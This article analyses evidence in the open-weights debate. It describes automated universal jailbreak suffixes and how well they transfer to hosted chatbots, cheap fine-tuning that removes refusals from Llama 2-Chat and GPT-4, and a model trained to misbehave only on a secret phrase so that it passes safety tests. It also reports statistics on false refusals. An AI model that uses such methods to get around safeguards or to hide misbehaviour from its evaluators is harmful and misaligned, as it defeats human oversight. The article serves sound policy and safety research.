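# Safety fine-tuning removal and universal jailbreaks as evidence in the open-weights policy debate

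## Refusal training and the choice between open and hosted models before mid-2023

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model that anyone can download and run, because its developer has released its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. The developer of a hosted model, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT, keeps the weights private and answers users' requests on its own servers. Researchers and companies have argued since at least 2019 about whether to release the weights of capable language models, and in 2023 experiments produced two kinds of evidence. Some researchers trained away the safety behaviour of downloaded models for a few hundred dollars or less. Others used open models to generate strings of text that made a model answer requests it would normally refuse, and found that the same strings sometimes worked on hosted models. The first result counts fairly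 directly against releasing weights. The second is harder to weigh, since it exposed a weakness in hosted models but researchers needed open ones to find it.

### Safeguards inside and outside the weights

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency that later reported on open weights, describes weights as numerical values that a model learns during training and that determine its output for a given input. Developers set them in stages. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text (a token) across an enormous collection of writing, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta used 2 trillion tokens to pretrain its Llama 2 models, and that the largest, with 70 billion parameters (roughly, weights), took about 1.7 million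 hours of processor time. A pretrained model continues a text in whatever direction the text suggests, so if the text is a request for a scam email, the likely continuation is a scam email.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a much smaller set of examples. Refusal training is fine-tuning that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Trainers show the model harmful requests together with refusals, or have people compare several responses and reward the model for the safer one. A small amount of data can change behaviour a great deal. On a standard test of toxic language, the pretrained 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave toxic output 24.6 percent of the time, while the fine-tuned chat version did so 0.01 percent of the time.

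A model's tendency to refuse is stored in the same weights as everything else it has learned. Developers have no separate component to lock, and anyone who has the weights can fine-tune them again.

Other safeguards sit outside the weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) lists filters that block unsafe requests, limits on how much a user can generate, logs of user inputs, and mandatory accounts that a provider can tie to its rules. These all run on the machine that serves the model, so users cannot switch them off when the provider hosts it, but they are optional for users who run the model on their own machines. Solaiman noted that downloading a model makes such controls easier to weaken or disable.

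Researchers usually describe how well refusals hold with two numbers. The refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines, and the attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that it answers under attack. Suppose a model declines 190 of 200 harmful requests and answers the other 10, a refusal rate of 95 percent. A tester then adds a jailbreak (an input that gets past the refusals without changing the weights) to each request, and the model declines 70, produces useless text for 10 and answers 120. The refusal rate is now 35 percent and the attack success rate is 60 percent. They do not add up to 100 because of the useless replies, and a tester who counted those as successes would report an attack success rate of 65 percent. Since the model answered 10 requests without the jailbreak, the net effect of the jailbreak is 110 more answers.

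A high refusal rate is desirable only on harmful requests. Meta tested for false refusals with 210 harmless prompts that look alarming, including a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe. Touvron and colleagues found that adding safety data made false refusals more common. The false refusal rate stayed low on ordinary requests, at about 0.05 percent, but was much higher on the 210 borderline prompts.

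### What a developer can do after release

The choice between releasing weights and hosting a model settles which of these safeguards the developer still controls afterwards.

| | After releasing the weights | While hosting the model |
|---|---|---|
| Patch a flaw | Can publish a corrected version, but old copies go on working | Can replace the model for every user at once |
| Monitor use | Has no view of what people do with their copies | Can log requests and look for abuse |
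| Revoke access | Can ask websites to take the files down, but cannot recall copies | Can ban an account or withdraw a capability |
| Filter requests and answers | Can supply a filter that each user may leave off | Can run the filter on every request |

When developers release a model's weights, they give up control that users often want. NTIA points out that running a model locally lets hospitals and banks use it without sharing their data with the developer, and that fine-tuning lets people adapt a model to a language its developers neglected. Fine-tuning also takes far less skill and computing power than training a model from scratch, whether the purpose is harmful or good.

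A provider may use the powers in the right-hand column badly or too late. People were already jailbreaking hosted models, and Solaiman warned that a system can be vulnerable to attack even when outsiders can only query it. Still, a provider that notices an attack can respond to it.

### Staged release and structured access

OpenAI made the first prominent attempt at a compromise between releasing a model openly and keeping it closed. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, and released only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. It released the next two in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that OpenAI feared fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social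 media, and wanted time to study the smaller models before releasing the larger ones. GPT-2 had no refusal training, so OpenAI relied on the delay as the safeguard.

OpenAI monitored public forums during those months and found discussion of misuse, which had declined by mid-May, but no direct misuse. This is weak evidence of safety, as Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged, because state agencies and serious criminals do not plan on public forums. They also accepted that withholding a model works only temporarily. Once OpenAI had described GPT-2 and released the smaller versions, determined outsiders could build their own, and one group of students published a similar model partly to show it was possible.

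OpenAI's report also describes an early experiment in fine-tuning for harm. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing and found that it learned the nuances of an ideology relatively quickly. GPT-2 had no refusals to remove, so the experiment showed only how readily someone with the weights could add a harmful tendency.

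Two years later Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, described staged release as a way to gain time and recommended making better use of that time through independent audits between the stages. A neutral third party would decide who got early access, so that auditors would not fear losing it if they reported something unflattering.

In *Structured Access*, Toby Shevlane (2022), a researcher at the University of Oxford, criticized staged release for treating a model as information and focusing on how much to disclose and when. He argued that no amount of disclosure is right for technology with both good and bad uses, because users need a certain amount of information to use it at all, and with that information they can use it for anything. One of his examples is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft published without the last piece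 of code needed to produce text because its makers worried about offensive output. Users either could not run it or found substitute code online and had full use of the model.

Shevlane's alternative, which he called structured access, was to let people use a model without giving them its weights. This needs two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what, either through the model's training or through rules and vetting. Modification and reproduction controls stop the user from altering or rebuilding the model to escape the use controls, which do little without them. Shevlane wrote that a developer might train a model to a high standard of safety, but if it then publishes the weights, users can retrain the model to do what the developer had taken care to prevent. He made this argument well before anyone had tested it on a chat model with refusal training.

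By Shevlane's standard, GPT-2's release was not structured access, because its smaller versions were worse at everything, not just at harmful tasks, and nothing stopped people from modifying them. GPT-3 did qualify, because OpenAI offered it from 2020 only through its own service. OpenAI sorted uses into permitted, forbidden and case-by-case, monitored customers' use and could cut off those who broke the rules. Shevlane did not rule out structured access for models on users' own machines, and listed early techniques for encrypting weights or making them resist fine-tuning, but he called this an uphill struggle.

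### The case for openness

An obvious objection to structured access is that it gives power to the companies that run the service. Shevlane replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access, and that publishing a model lets each user run it but gives them no say in how anybody else does. Shevlane also argued that wide availability may mostly help those who are already powerful, much as selling handcuffs to the public does not give everyone the power of arrest. These are reasonable points, but the first relies on institutions that Shevlane was proposing and that did not yet exist, so in practice the provider set the rules.

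Solaiman placed releases on a scale with six levels, from fully closed to fully open, and counted concentration of power among the main reasons for moving toward the open end. A few rich companies, mostly in Western countries, were choosing what models would do and who could examine them. Outsiders need some access to audit a model, and researchers need more than a chat window to study how it works. Her survey of releases from 2018 to 2022 found that language models with fewer than six billion parameters tended to be open, while more powerful ones, especially from large companies, tended to be closed. On this view, closed release left the most capable models with the least outside scrutiny.

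Solaiman did not regard openness as safe either. She also doubted the compromise of letting only approved people download a model, because researchers share things with colleagues and a developer cannot see them do it. She published this in February 2023, the same month Meta tried that compromise.

### The LLaMA leak and the senators' letter

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of pretrained models with up to 65 billion parameters. In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), Meta argued that smaller, efficient models would let researchers without large computing facilities study the technology. To prevent misuse, Meta licensed the models for noncommercial research only and approved applicants case by case (Meta, 2023).

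Within days, somebody posted a download link for Meta's model on the message board 4chan. It was the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public, according to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. In CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, a Meta spokesperson defended the release strategy as balancing responsibility and openness. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told CyberScoop that Meta was "in the worst place of all", because its model was still fairly closed to the general public but open to any malicious actor who looked for it. Guzman (2023), in *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate*, reported that advocates of open research expected the leak to push developers to build safeguards. Meta said it would continue with open research, while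 most of the other large companies kept their models closed.

After LLaMA leaked, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the chair and ranking member of the Senate subcommittee on privacy and technology, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg on 6 June 2023 to ask how Meta had assessed the risk of releasing the model (U.S. Senate, 2023). The senators accepted that open models help outsiders find and fix vulnerabilities, that closed development may entrench the largest firms, and that criminals had misused ChatGPT too. But they objected that, at this stage of the technology, a developer can update and control a centralised model more effectively when abuse appears. They asked whether Meta had considered offering LLaMA through a service instead, and whether it had any policy on when a model is too capable to release. VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak* quoted experts who saw the letter as a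 threat to open-source AI.

The senators also compared how ChatGPT and LLaMA responded to a request for a note from a supposed son begging for money. ChatGPT declined, and LLaMA wrote it. This is poor evidence about openness, because ChatGPT had refusal training and LLaMA, a pretrained model, did not. A hosted LLaMA with no filters would presumably have written the same note. The comparison is more informative about refusal training, and a company that wanted to keep releasing weights could address that complaint by training its next model to refuse. The senators' other complaint, about control after release, would remain.

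### Meta's safety case for Llama 2-Chat

In July 2023, Meta publicly released Llama 2 for research and commercial use, under a licence and an acceptable use policy, along with a fine-tuned chat version, Llama 2-Chat. Touvron and colleagues describe months of safety testing, so the senators' letter of June 2023 cannot have prompted that work.

The safety training had three parts. First, annotators wrote prompts meant to provoke unsafe answers, along with safe answers for the model to imitate. After a few thousand of these examples, Meta switched to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which annotators picked the safest of several responses. Meta used their choices to train a second model to score safety, then trained the chat model to produce responses that scored highly. Third, in context distillation, Meta put an instruction to be safe in front of a prompt, collected the better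 answers that resulted, and trained the model to give them without the instruction.

Over 350 people then red-teamed the model, looking for failures before users could find them. Meta counted the prompts per person per hour that drew a violating response. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this rate fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds. The testers also checked whether the models could help with nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons. Touvron and colleagues report in one sentence that the findings were marginal and that Meta mitigated them.

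In the final comparison, three raters scored each answer to roughly 2,000 adversarial prompts on a five-point scale, and the majority decided whether it was a violation. Llama 2-Chat did as well as or better than most of the other models, including ChatGPT, though Touvron and colleagues warned that the content standards probably favoured their model. Falcon, a rival open model, scored about as well as the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat (3.88 against 4.45 percent violations), largely because its answers were only a sentence or two long, which left less room for unsafe content but also for useful content.

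Meta justified the release mainly by its expected benefits: wider scrutiny, more innovation, lower costs for small businesses and less concentration of expertise. It treated safety training as a condition. Touvron and colleagues expected open release to be a net benefit "when done safely", and cited their progress in limiting harmful responses. That condition led Meta to hold back the 34-billion-parameter models, which it had not had time to red-team sufficiently.

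Meta released the pretrained Llama 2 models alongside the chat models, so anyone who wanted a version without refusal training could download one. Meta had chosen not to filter the pretrained models' training data aggressively, so that they would suit more purposes. Touvron and colleagues told users to add their own safeguards before deploying them.

Touvron and colleagues wrote that Meta had tried to tune the Llama 2-Chat models to avoid topics such as bioterrorism and cybercrime and to reduce any capabilities they might have offered there. The red-teaming and the rated prompts measured avoidance more than capability, because a model that declines a question may still be able to answer it. Both exercises also tested the weights as Meta released them, not how the models would behave after someone else had fine-tuned them. Other researchers tried such fine-tuning within months.

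## Jailbreak strings that worked across models

Zou, Wang and colleagues published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* in July 2023, the month Meta released Llama 2-Chat. The paper described a way to make Llama 2-Chat answer harmful requests without changing its weights. A program searches for a string of text, often close to gibberish, that makes a model likely to comply when a user adds it to the end of a request. The researchers developed their strings on open models and then tried them on hosted ones, including ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude, where some of them also worked.

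Until then, people had mostly written jailbreaks by hand, inventing scenarios that misled a chatbot. This took ingenuity, and providers could often patch them. Earlier attempts to automate the work had little success against models trained to refuse harmful requests. Zou and colleagues used a computer search to find universal jailbreaks, single strings that would work for many different requests. The search requires a model's weights, so outsiders can run it only on open models.

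The researchers discovered by chance that their attack transferred to hosted models. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, they had already attacked Meta's open chatbot when one of them, Zifan Wang, tried the method on ChatGPT.

### The design of the experiment

Zou and colleagues built a test set called AdvBench, with 500 harmful instructions on subjects such as cybercrime, misinformation and violence. They wrote 50 examples themselves and had an "uncensored" open model produce more in the same style. They counted an attack as successful if the model made a reasonable attempt to follow the instruction, even if the result was poor. The success rate therefore measures how often refusals failed, but is weak evidence of how much the answers would have helped a criminal.

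In the first experiment, they developed one string on a single open model using 25 requests, then tested it on the same model with 100 new requests. They did this separately for the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2-Chat, which Meta had spent months making safe, and Vicuna, a chat model that academic researchers had made by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA on conversations with ChatGPT. The string developed on Vicuna worked for 98 percent of the new requests, and the one developed on Llama 2-Chat worked for 84 percent. An older automatic method did just as well on Vicuna but worked for only 35 percent of requests on Llama 2-Chat.

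The transfer experiment used four strings. Two were developed on two sizes of Vicuna, and a third on those models plus two sizes of Guanaco, another open chat model. The fourth combined the other three. The experiment then tested the strings on models that had not been used to develop them, with 388 new requests.

Success rates, in percent of test requests:

| Model attacked | No string | One string | Better of two strings | Any of four strings |
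|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B (open; string developed on it) | – | 98 | – | – |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B (open; string developed on it) | – | 84 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 (hosted) | 1.8 | 47.4 | 34.3 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4 (hosted) | 8.0 | 29.1 | 34.5 | 46.9 |
| Claude 1 (hosted) | 0.0 | 37.6 | 2.6 | 47.9 |
| Claude 2 (hosted) | 0.0 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 2.1 |
| PaLM-2 (hosted) | 0.0 | 36.1 | 31.7 | 66.0 |

For the hosted models, the "one string" column gives results for the string developed on Vicuna and Guanaco together, and the next column gives results for whichever of the two Vicuna strings did better. Zou and colleagues scored Google's PaLM-2 more leniently than the other models. Because its answers varied, they collected eight for each attempt and counted a success if any of them complied.

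They also tried the strings on open models they had not used in the search. The success rate was close to 100 percent on several of these and markedly lower on at least one, ChatGLM-6B. These figures are for the best of three strings on each model.

### What the 47 percent for GPT-4 means

GPT-4 complied with about 31 of the 388 requests when nobody attacked it, and with about 113 (29.1 percent) when the researchers added the Vicuna and Guanaco string. For about 182 requests, or 47 percent, at least one of four strings worked. People often quote that 47 percent as the rate at which the experiment jailbroke GPT-4. It is a reasonable estimate of what a patient attacker could have achieved, since trying four strings takes very little time. It is too high as a success rate for a universal jailbreak, and the 29.1 percent for a single string is closer.

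The strings also tended to succeed on the same requests. Three of the four had success rates on GPT-4 of 34.5, 29.1 and 24.2 percent. If their successes had been independent, at least one of those three would have worked on about 65 percent of requests, but at least one of the four worked on only 47 percent.

Other success rates are also cited because Zou and colleagues give several. Their introduction mentions rates of up to 84 percent on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and their overview gives 53.6 percent for GPT-4. Neither figure matches the detailed results in the table. The Center for AI Safety, which took part in the research, described the companies' safety controls as "almost useless" against the attack in its *AI Safety Newsletter #17*. This is fair for GPT-3.5 but clearly wrong for Claude 2, on which, even with four strings, the attack succeeded only about one time in fifty.

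The strings worked better with a person's help. One of the researchers took the requests for which the strings had failed on GPT-3.5 and spent up to 30 seconds rewording each, after which nearly all of them worked. The group also got harmful answers from Claude 2 by preparing the conversation by hand before using a string. The table includes only results from the automated attack without this help.

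### Why a string might transfer

One of the two explanations Zou and colleagues offered for why a string developed on one model should work on another is that Vicuna's makers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers, so it was in some sense a small copy of GPT-3.5. Researchers studying image-recognition systems had found that attacks transfer much better between a model and its copy than between unrelated models. This would account for the strings' high success on GPT-3.5 and their near failure on Claude 2. It would also make the results weaker evidence than they seem about whether newer models were becoming more robust, because the practice model happened to resemble one of the targets.

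The other explanation is that language models pick up the same exploitable patterns because they learn from much the same text. Armando Solar-Lezama, a computer scientist at MIT, made a similar suggestion to WIRED, though he called it "extremely surprising" that the attack worked so well on several companies' systems.

The results fit a mixture of the two. Resemblance to ChatGPT would not explain why the single string developed on Vicuna and Guanaco worked more often on Claude 1 than on GPT-4. Zou and colleagues proposed a better test, in which researchers would make similar copies of Claude and GPT-4, develop strings on the copies and check whether they worked more often on the originals. They reported that strings developed on LLaMA models fine-tuned on Claude's answers had the highest average success across a group of other models, but that average does not show whether the strings worked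 especially well on Claude.

The researchers suspected that Claude's chat website, but not its API for developers, filtered requests before they reached the model. If so, some of Claude's apparent robustness came from a safeguard outside the weights.

### How the companies responded

Zou and colleagues told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic about the attack before publishing it. They then released their method in full, arguing that it was simple, that similar techniques had already been published, and that any dedicated team would have found it. They thought the immediate harm was small because handmade jailbreaks were already widespread. However, Metz (2023) reported in the New York Times that they held back some of the strings.

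The companies blocked the published strings, but Zico Kolter, another author, sent WIRED new ones that worked on both ChatGPT and Bard, and said the group had thousands. OpenAI told WIRED it was working on ways to spot unusual patterns of activity and fix weaknesses as people found them. Anthropic said it was trying to strengthen the model itself while investigating "additional layers of defense". Google said it had built guardrails into Bard and would keep improving them.

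None of the companies claimed to have a general solution. On their paper's website, Zou and colleagues doubted that providers could ever fully patch the weakness, since researchers had worked on the same problem in image recognition for ten years without solving it. That comparison is suggestive, but a company that runs a chatbot can also use filters and account bans, which don't require the model to be immune.

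### Later tests of transfer

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested the claim of universal transfer more stringently. They developed three strings on each of three combinations of open models that Zou and colleagues had also used, then tried the strings on 13 open models. To isolate each string's effect, they subtracted the share of requests that a model answered without a string from the share it answered with one. They used a separate model to judge whether each answer was harmful.

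The strings transferred inconsistently. They worked somewhat on a few models, but on average had no effect on Llama 2-Chat 7B, Google's Gemma 7B or one version of Starling. Even within a family, strings developed on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat failed on the 13-billion-parameter version, and vice versa. The strings Meade and colleagues developed on the larger model raised even that model's own rate of harmful answers by an average of only 4 percentage points.

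The models that best resisted jailbreaks, such as Llama 2-Chat, had been trained on people's or other models' preferences between answers. Models trained only to imitate good answers were much easier to jailbreak, even when they seemed safe. One of these, Saferpaca, gave harmful answers to only 2.1 percent of plain requests across five test sets, but strings developed on other models often worked on it. A low rate of harmful answers to ordinary requests is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist attack.

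Meade and colleagues did not think their findings contradicted the earlier results. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 on human preferences too, so it should have resisted the attacks if it followed the pattern among the open models. Its failure to resist gives some support to the idea that Vicuna's resemblance to ChatGPT mattered. The GPT-4 result is harder to interpret because OpenAI might have blocked attacks of this kind by 2024 without announcing it.

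The two papers differ partly because of how they measured success. Meade and colleagues wrote that the 2023 experiment detected refusals by looking for stock phrases of apology. They called this method brittle, and it can count useless replies as successes. They also pointed out that many AdvBench requests are similar (25 contain the word "bomb"), which makes it easier for one string to work on many.

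Meade and colleagues' own test was small, with 25 requests in the main comparison and at most 24 hours for each search. They also set a demanding standard, calling transfer consistent only if a string worked on most other models, and a method reliable only if most searches produced a good string. An attacker needs only one string that works on one target, and Meade and colleagues said they had not ruled out that such strings exist.

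More recent work supports a middle position. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati, Kolter and colleagues (2025) generated 10,000 strings for each of four open models, 100 for each of 100 harmful requests. They found that transfer happens but depends on the model, the request and the string. Some requests got through with almost any string, which may be why the four strings of 2023 overlapped so much on GPT-4. Some strings failed on the request they were made for but worked on others.

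Ball and colleagues traced part of this to a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. Requests that triggered this pattern weakly were easier to get answered, and strings that transferred well tended to suppress it. Similarity in meaning between requests was a much weaker predictor. Transfer is therefore unlikely to be an accident of wording. However, the study tested only four models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, two of them from 2023, so it does not show whether the result holds for the large hosted models of 2025 or 2026.

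They also tested transfer in both directions between two models and found that strings developed on Meta's Llama 3.2, which was harder to jailbreak, worked better on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 than strings developed on Qwen worked on Llama. This is only one pair, but if the pattern holds more generally, an attacker who develops strings on a weakly defended open model to use against a well-defended hosted one is working in the direction that transfers less well.

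### Open models as practice targets

Matt Fredrikson, another author of the 2023 paper, said in the university's announcement that people could attack even a huge closed model by learning how to attack smaller open ones. Metz connected this with the criticism Meta was already facing for releasing its models, and expected the dispute over openness to become more heated. The argument against release is that an open model lets attackers test their methods in private as often as they like, so the provider of the hosted model sees only the finished attack.

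This differs from the usual argument against releasing weights because the open model doesn't have to be dangerous itself. A small model that can't provide useful information about weapons could still help someone jailbreak a large one that can. A rule that restricted only the most capable open models would leave smaller ones available for developing jailbreaks.

The argument holds only if jailbreak strings transfer to the hosted models that attackers want to use. In 2023, they transferred often to GPT-3.5, sometimes to GPT-4 and hardly ever to Claude 2. Later evidence from open models suggests that transfer can't be assumed.

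The case against open weights also depends on their giving attackers something they could not easily get elsewhere, and this part of the case looks weaker. Scientific American described an experiment in which researchers told one chatbot to act as a research assistant and help write jailbreaks for others. Its prompts worked 42.5 percent of the time on GPT-4 and 61 percent of the time on Claude 2. The requests and scoring differed from those of Zou and colleagues, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but Claude 2 was evidently much less robust to persuasive prose than to strings found by computer search. Writing prompts this way does not require access to any model's weights. Tangermann, in *Researchers Find Easy Way to Jailbreak Every Major AI*, later reported a claim by the AI security firm HiddenLayer that a single technique got past the safeguards of nearly every major model, including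 Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3.7. The firm has an interest in such findings, and its technique was not a test of the 2023 strings.

Withholding the next open model would not remove Vicuna, Guanaco and Llama 2 from the many computers that already have them. For rehearsing attacks, the marginal risk of another release depends on whether the new model is a better practice target than the old ones. If Zou and colleagues were right about Vicuna, the releases to worry about are open models trained on a hosted model's answers. A provider might then do more good by preventing others from training on its model's answers than by opposing open weights in general.

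Defenders also benefit from having open models to test attacks on. Solar-Lezama told WIRED that the research showed how important open models are for studying the weaknesses of AI systems. The providers could have run the same search on their own weights, but the outsiders who found the problem and warned them did not have access to those weights. The benefit depends on people reporting the weaknesses they find.

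### If hosted models fail as well

One can draw the opposite inference from the same table. If people can jailbreak ChatGPT with a string, keeping its weights private has not prevented misuse, so releasing weights gives up less safety than critics of release suppose. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, came close to the premise when he told WIRED that keeping AI capabilities away from bad actors was "a horse that's already fled the barn". He wanted researchers to worry less about aligning models and more about protecting the systems that people might attack with them, such as social networks, but he did not argue for releasing weights.

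This argument holds only if hosted models fail about as badly as open ones. Some did in 2023, but success rates were 86.6 percent on GPT-3.5 and 2.1 percent on Claude 2, too far apart to generalize about hosted models. The models being compared must also have similar abilities, because a jailbroken hosted model may be more dangerous than an open model with no refusals if it knows much more. WIRED described the answers the researchers obtained as fairly generic, and neither Zou and colleagues nor Meade and colleagues measured whether the answers would have helped anyone do harm.

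The two inferences also undermine each other. If attackers can easily jailbreak hosted models just by talking to them, hosting offers limited protection, as defenders of openness say, but open models add little as practice targets. If hosted models resist everything except attacks rehearsed on open ones, that rehearsal is a serious drawback of openness, and hosting is otherwise fairly safe. The jailbreaks that a chatbot helped to write suggest that the first case was closer to the truth for the models of 2023. Providers have since built stronger defences, which, if they work, weaken the claim that hosting makes little difference.

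Even in 2023, a jailbreak was less useful on a hosted model than on a downloaded one. Companies could block published strings on their own services, but Meta could not block them on other people's copies of Llama 2-Chat. Someone with a copy may not need a string if retraining the model to remove its safety training is easier.

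## Removing refusals by fine-tuning

In five papers from October and November 2023, researchers fine-tuned chat models until the models answered most harmful requests, at costs from under 20 cents to about $245. Where the researchers checked, the models stayed about as capable as before. Shevlane had warned in 2022 that users could do this to models with released weights. But two of the papers report the same result for OpenAI's hosted models, which customers can fine-tune through an OpenAI service, so not all of the evidence supports keeping weights private.

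### Downloaded models

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, used the fewest examples. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests paired with compliant answers, then tested it on 330 new requests based on the uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. GPT-4 scored the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. The share of answers that scored 5 rose from 0.3 percent to 50 percent with 10 examples, and to about 80 percent with 50 or 100.

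The same group also fine-tuned the model on popular collections of ordinary instructions and answers meant to make models more helpful. Its harmfulness rate rose to between 12 and 19 percent, depending on the collection. A company that adapts a chat model for customer service could therefore weaken its refusals by accident. Safety tests on the released model are a poor guide to how later versions will behave, even when the people who modify it mean no harm.

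To find out whether other models were as fragile as Llama 2-Chat, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Shadow Alignment*, fine-tuned eight chat models from five organizations on 100 harmful examples each. They reported that this took one GPU-hour, the equivalent of one graphics processor running for an hour. Before fine-tuning, the models answered 0 to 25.5 percent of 200 harmful questions, and afterwards they answered 98 to 99.5 percent. The questions covered three subjects absent from the training examples, so the models had not just memorized answers. Training in English also removed refusals in other languages. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat went from answering about 19 percent of the questions in both Chinese and French to answering 98.5 percent in Chinese and 92.5 percent in French.

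These were all fairly small models. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, fine-tuned the largest Llama 2-Chat model on a single GPU. They used LoRA, a common technique that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. The project cost less than $200, including the use of another model to write training examples. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests, and the altered one refused 5.

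In *BadLlama*, Gade, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter version, again for less than $200. They reported that refusals fell from 99 to 2 percent on AdvBench, the test set that Zou and colleagues had built for their jailbreak strings. They also examined the quality of the answers more closely than the other groups did. Three contractors, who did not know which model had written each reply, judged whether the replies to a second set of requests were refusals. One evaluator rated how useful the replies were, and the altered model's average was between moderately and very helpful.

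The papers measured how cheaply and thoroughly refusals could be removed. Neither group published its altered weights or training data, but hobbyists were already publishing similar models. Gade and colleagues compared their own model with an "uncensored" Llama 2 that anyone could download, which refused 13 percent of the AdvBench requests. They also found uncensored versions of Vicuna and Falcon.

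### Hosted models with a fine-tuning service

In 2023 OpenAI began to let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo. Customers upload examples, and OpenAI trains a private copy of the model that they can use without seeing its weights. Qi and colleagues uploaded 10 harmful examples, for less than 20 cents, and the harmfulness rate rose from 1.8 to 88.8 percent. OpenAI's screening of training data did not stop them, even when they uploaded 100 harmful examples. They then wrote 10 examples that contained nothing harmful but taught the model to put obedience first, and these worked almost as well.

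Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, used 340 examples to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, to stop refusing harmful requests. OpenAI restricted access to GPT-4 fine-tuning at the time, so few people could have repeated the work. The researchers had access because they were testing it in collaboration with the company. On 59 test requests, the original model gave 4 harmful answers and the fine-tuned model gave 56. Three of the original model's four were borderline, including an article promoting gambling. The researchers put the total cost below $245, mostly for people to write harmful requests. This included about $63 for fine-tuning, which they estimated from the GPT-3.5 price because OpenAI had not set one for GPT-4.

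Zhan and colleagues got the answers in their training data from an uncensored version of Llama 2 70B. An open model without refusals therefore helped to remove the refusals of a more capable hosted model, which adds to the worry about open models as practice targets. But the open model was more a convenience than a necessity, since Yang and colleagues got their training answers from an older hosted OpenAI model that would still respond to harmful questions.

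A provider can inspect the data customers upload, and OpenAI added filters after Zhan and colleagues reported their results. The filters caught some harmful prompts, but the group's training examples still passed. A filter that looks for harmful text also cannot catch an attack that uses only harmless text. *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (December 2023) reports that OpenAI's filter blocked harmful training data for GPT-4, but that harmless data passed and raised the model's average harmfulness from 1.07 to 4.6 on a five-point scale.

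Qi and colleagues tried two other defences. Adding 100 safe examples to 100 harmful ones reduced GPT-3.5's harmfulness rate after fine-tuning from 91.8 to 23 percent, still far above the original 1.8 percent. A provider could also test each altered model before handing it over. To see whether a customer could cheat such a test, the researchers trained a model to misbehave only when a request included a secret phrase. Its harmfulness rate was 4.2 percent on ordinary requests and 63.3 percent with the phrase.

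These experiments show that keeping weights private protects refusals only while the provider also controls who can modify the model. In Shevlane's terms, a fine-tuning service relaxes the controls on modification. But OpenAI could still change its filters, ban a customer or close the service, so the results on hosted models are stronger evidence against fine-tuning services than against hosting.

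### The results side by side

Lermen et al. and Gade et al. counted refusals, while the other three groups counted harmful or rule-breaking answers. Neither of the first two groups gave the size of its training set, but *Badllama 3* (Volkov, 2024), a sequel from the same organization, Palisade Research, put them at about 5,000 and 18,000 examples.

| Paper and model | Access needed | Examples | Cost | Before and after | General ability |
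|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues: GPT-3.5 Turbo | Fine-tuning service | 10 | Under $0.20 | Harmful answers: 1.8% to 88.8% | Not in the main results |
| Qi and colleagues: Llama 2-Chat 7B | Weights | 100 | Not given | Harmful answers: 0.3% to 80% | Not in the main results |
| Yang and colleagues: Llama 2-Chat 13B | Weights | 100 | One GPU-hour | Answers breaking the rules: 0% to 99.5% | Average of six tests: 55.8 to 55.1 |
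| Lermen and colleagues: Llama 2-Chat 70B | Weights | About 5,000 | Under $200 | Refusals: 95% to 0.6% | Exam questions: 62% to 63% |
| Gade and colleagues: Llama 2-Chat 13B | Weights | About 18,000 | Under $200 | Refusals: 99% to 2.1% | Slightly lower on most of eight tests |
| Zhan and colleagues: GPT-4 | Fine-tuning service | 340 | Under $245 (estimate) | Harmful answers: 6.8% to 94.9% | Exam questions: 82% to 81.3% |

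Removing refusals takes far less compute than pretraining the model. Gade and colleagues paid $1.50 per GPU-hour, so their $200 budget bought at most 133 GPU-hours. That is less than 0.04 percent of the 368,640 GPU-hours that Touvron and colleagues report Meta spent on pretraining the same model. Yang and colleagues used far fewer examples on a model of the same size and needed only one GPU-hour, or about 0.0003 percent of the pretraining time.

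This ratio shows how much ability an attacker gets without having to develop it, but it does not compare the effort of removing refusals with the effort of training them. Yang and colleagues noted that Meta had used about 100,000 examples for safety training, a thousand times as many as they needed to undo it.

### Why so little training is enough

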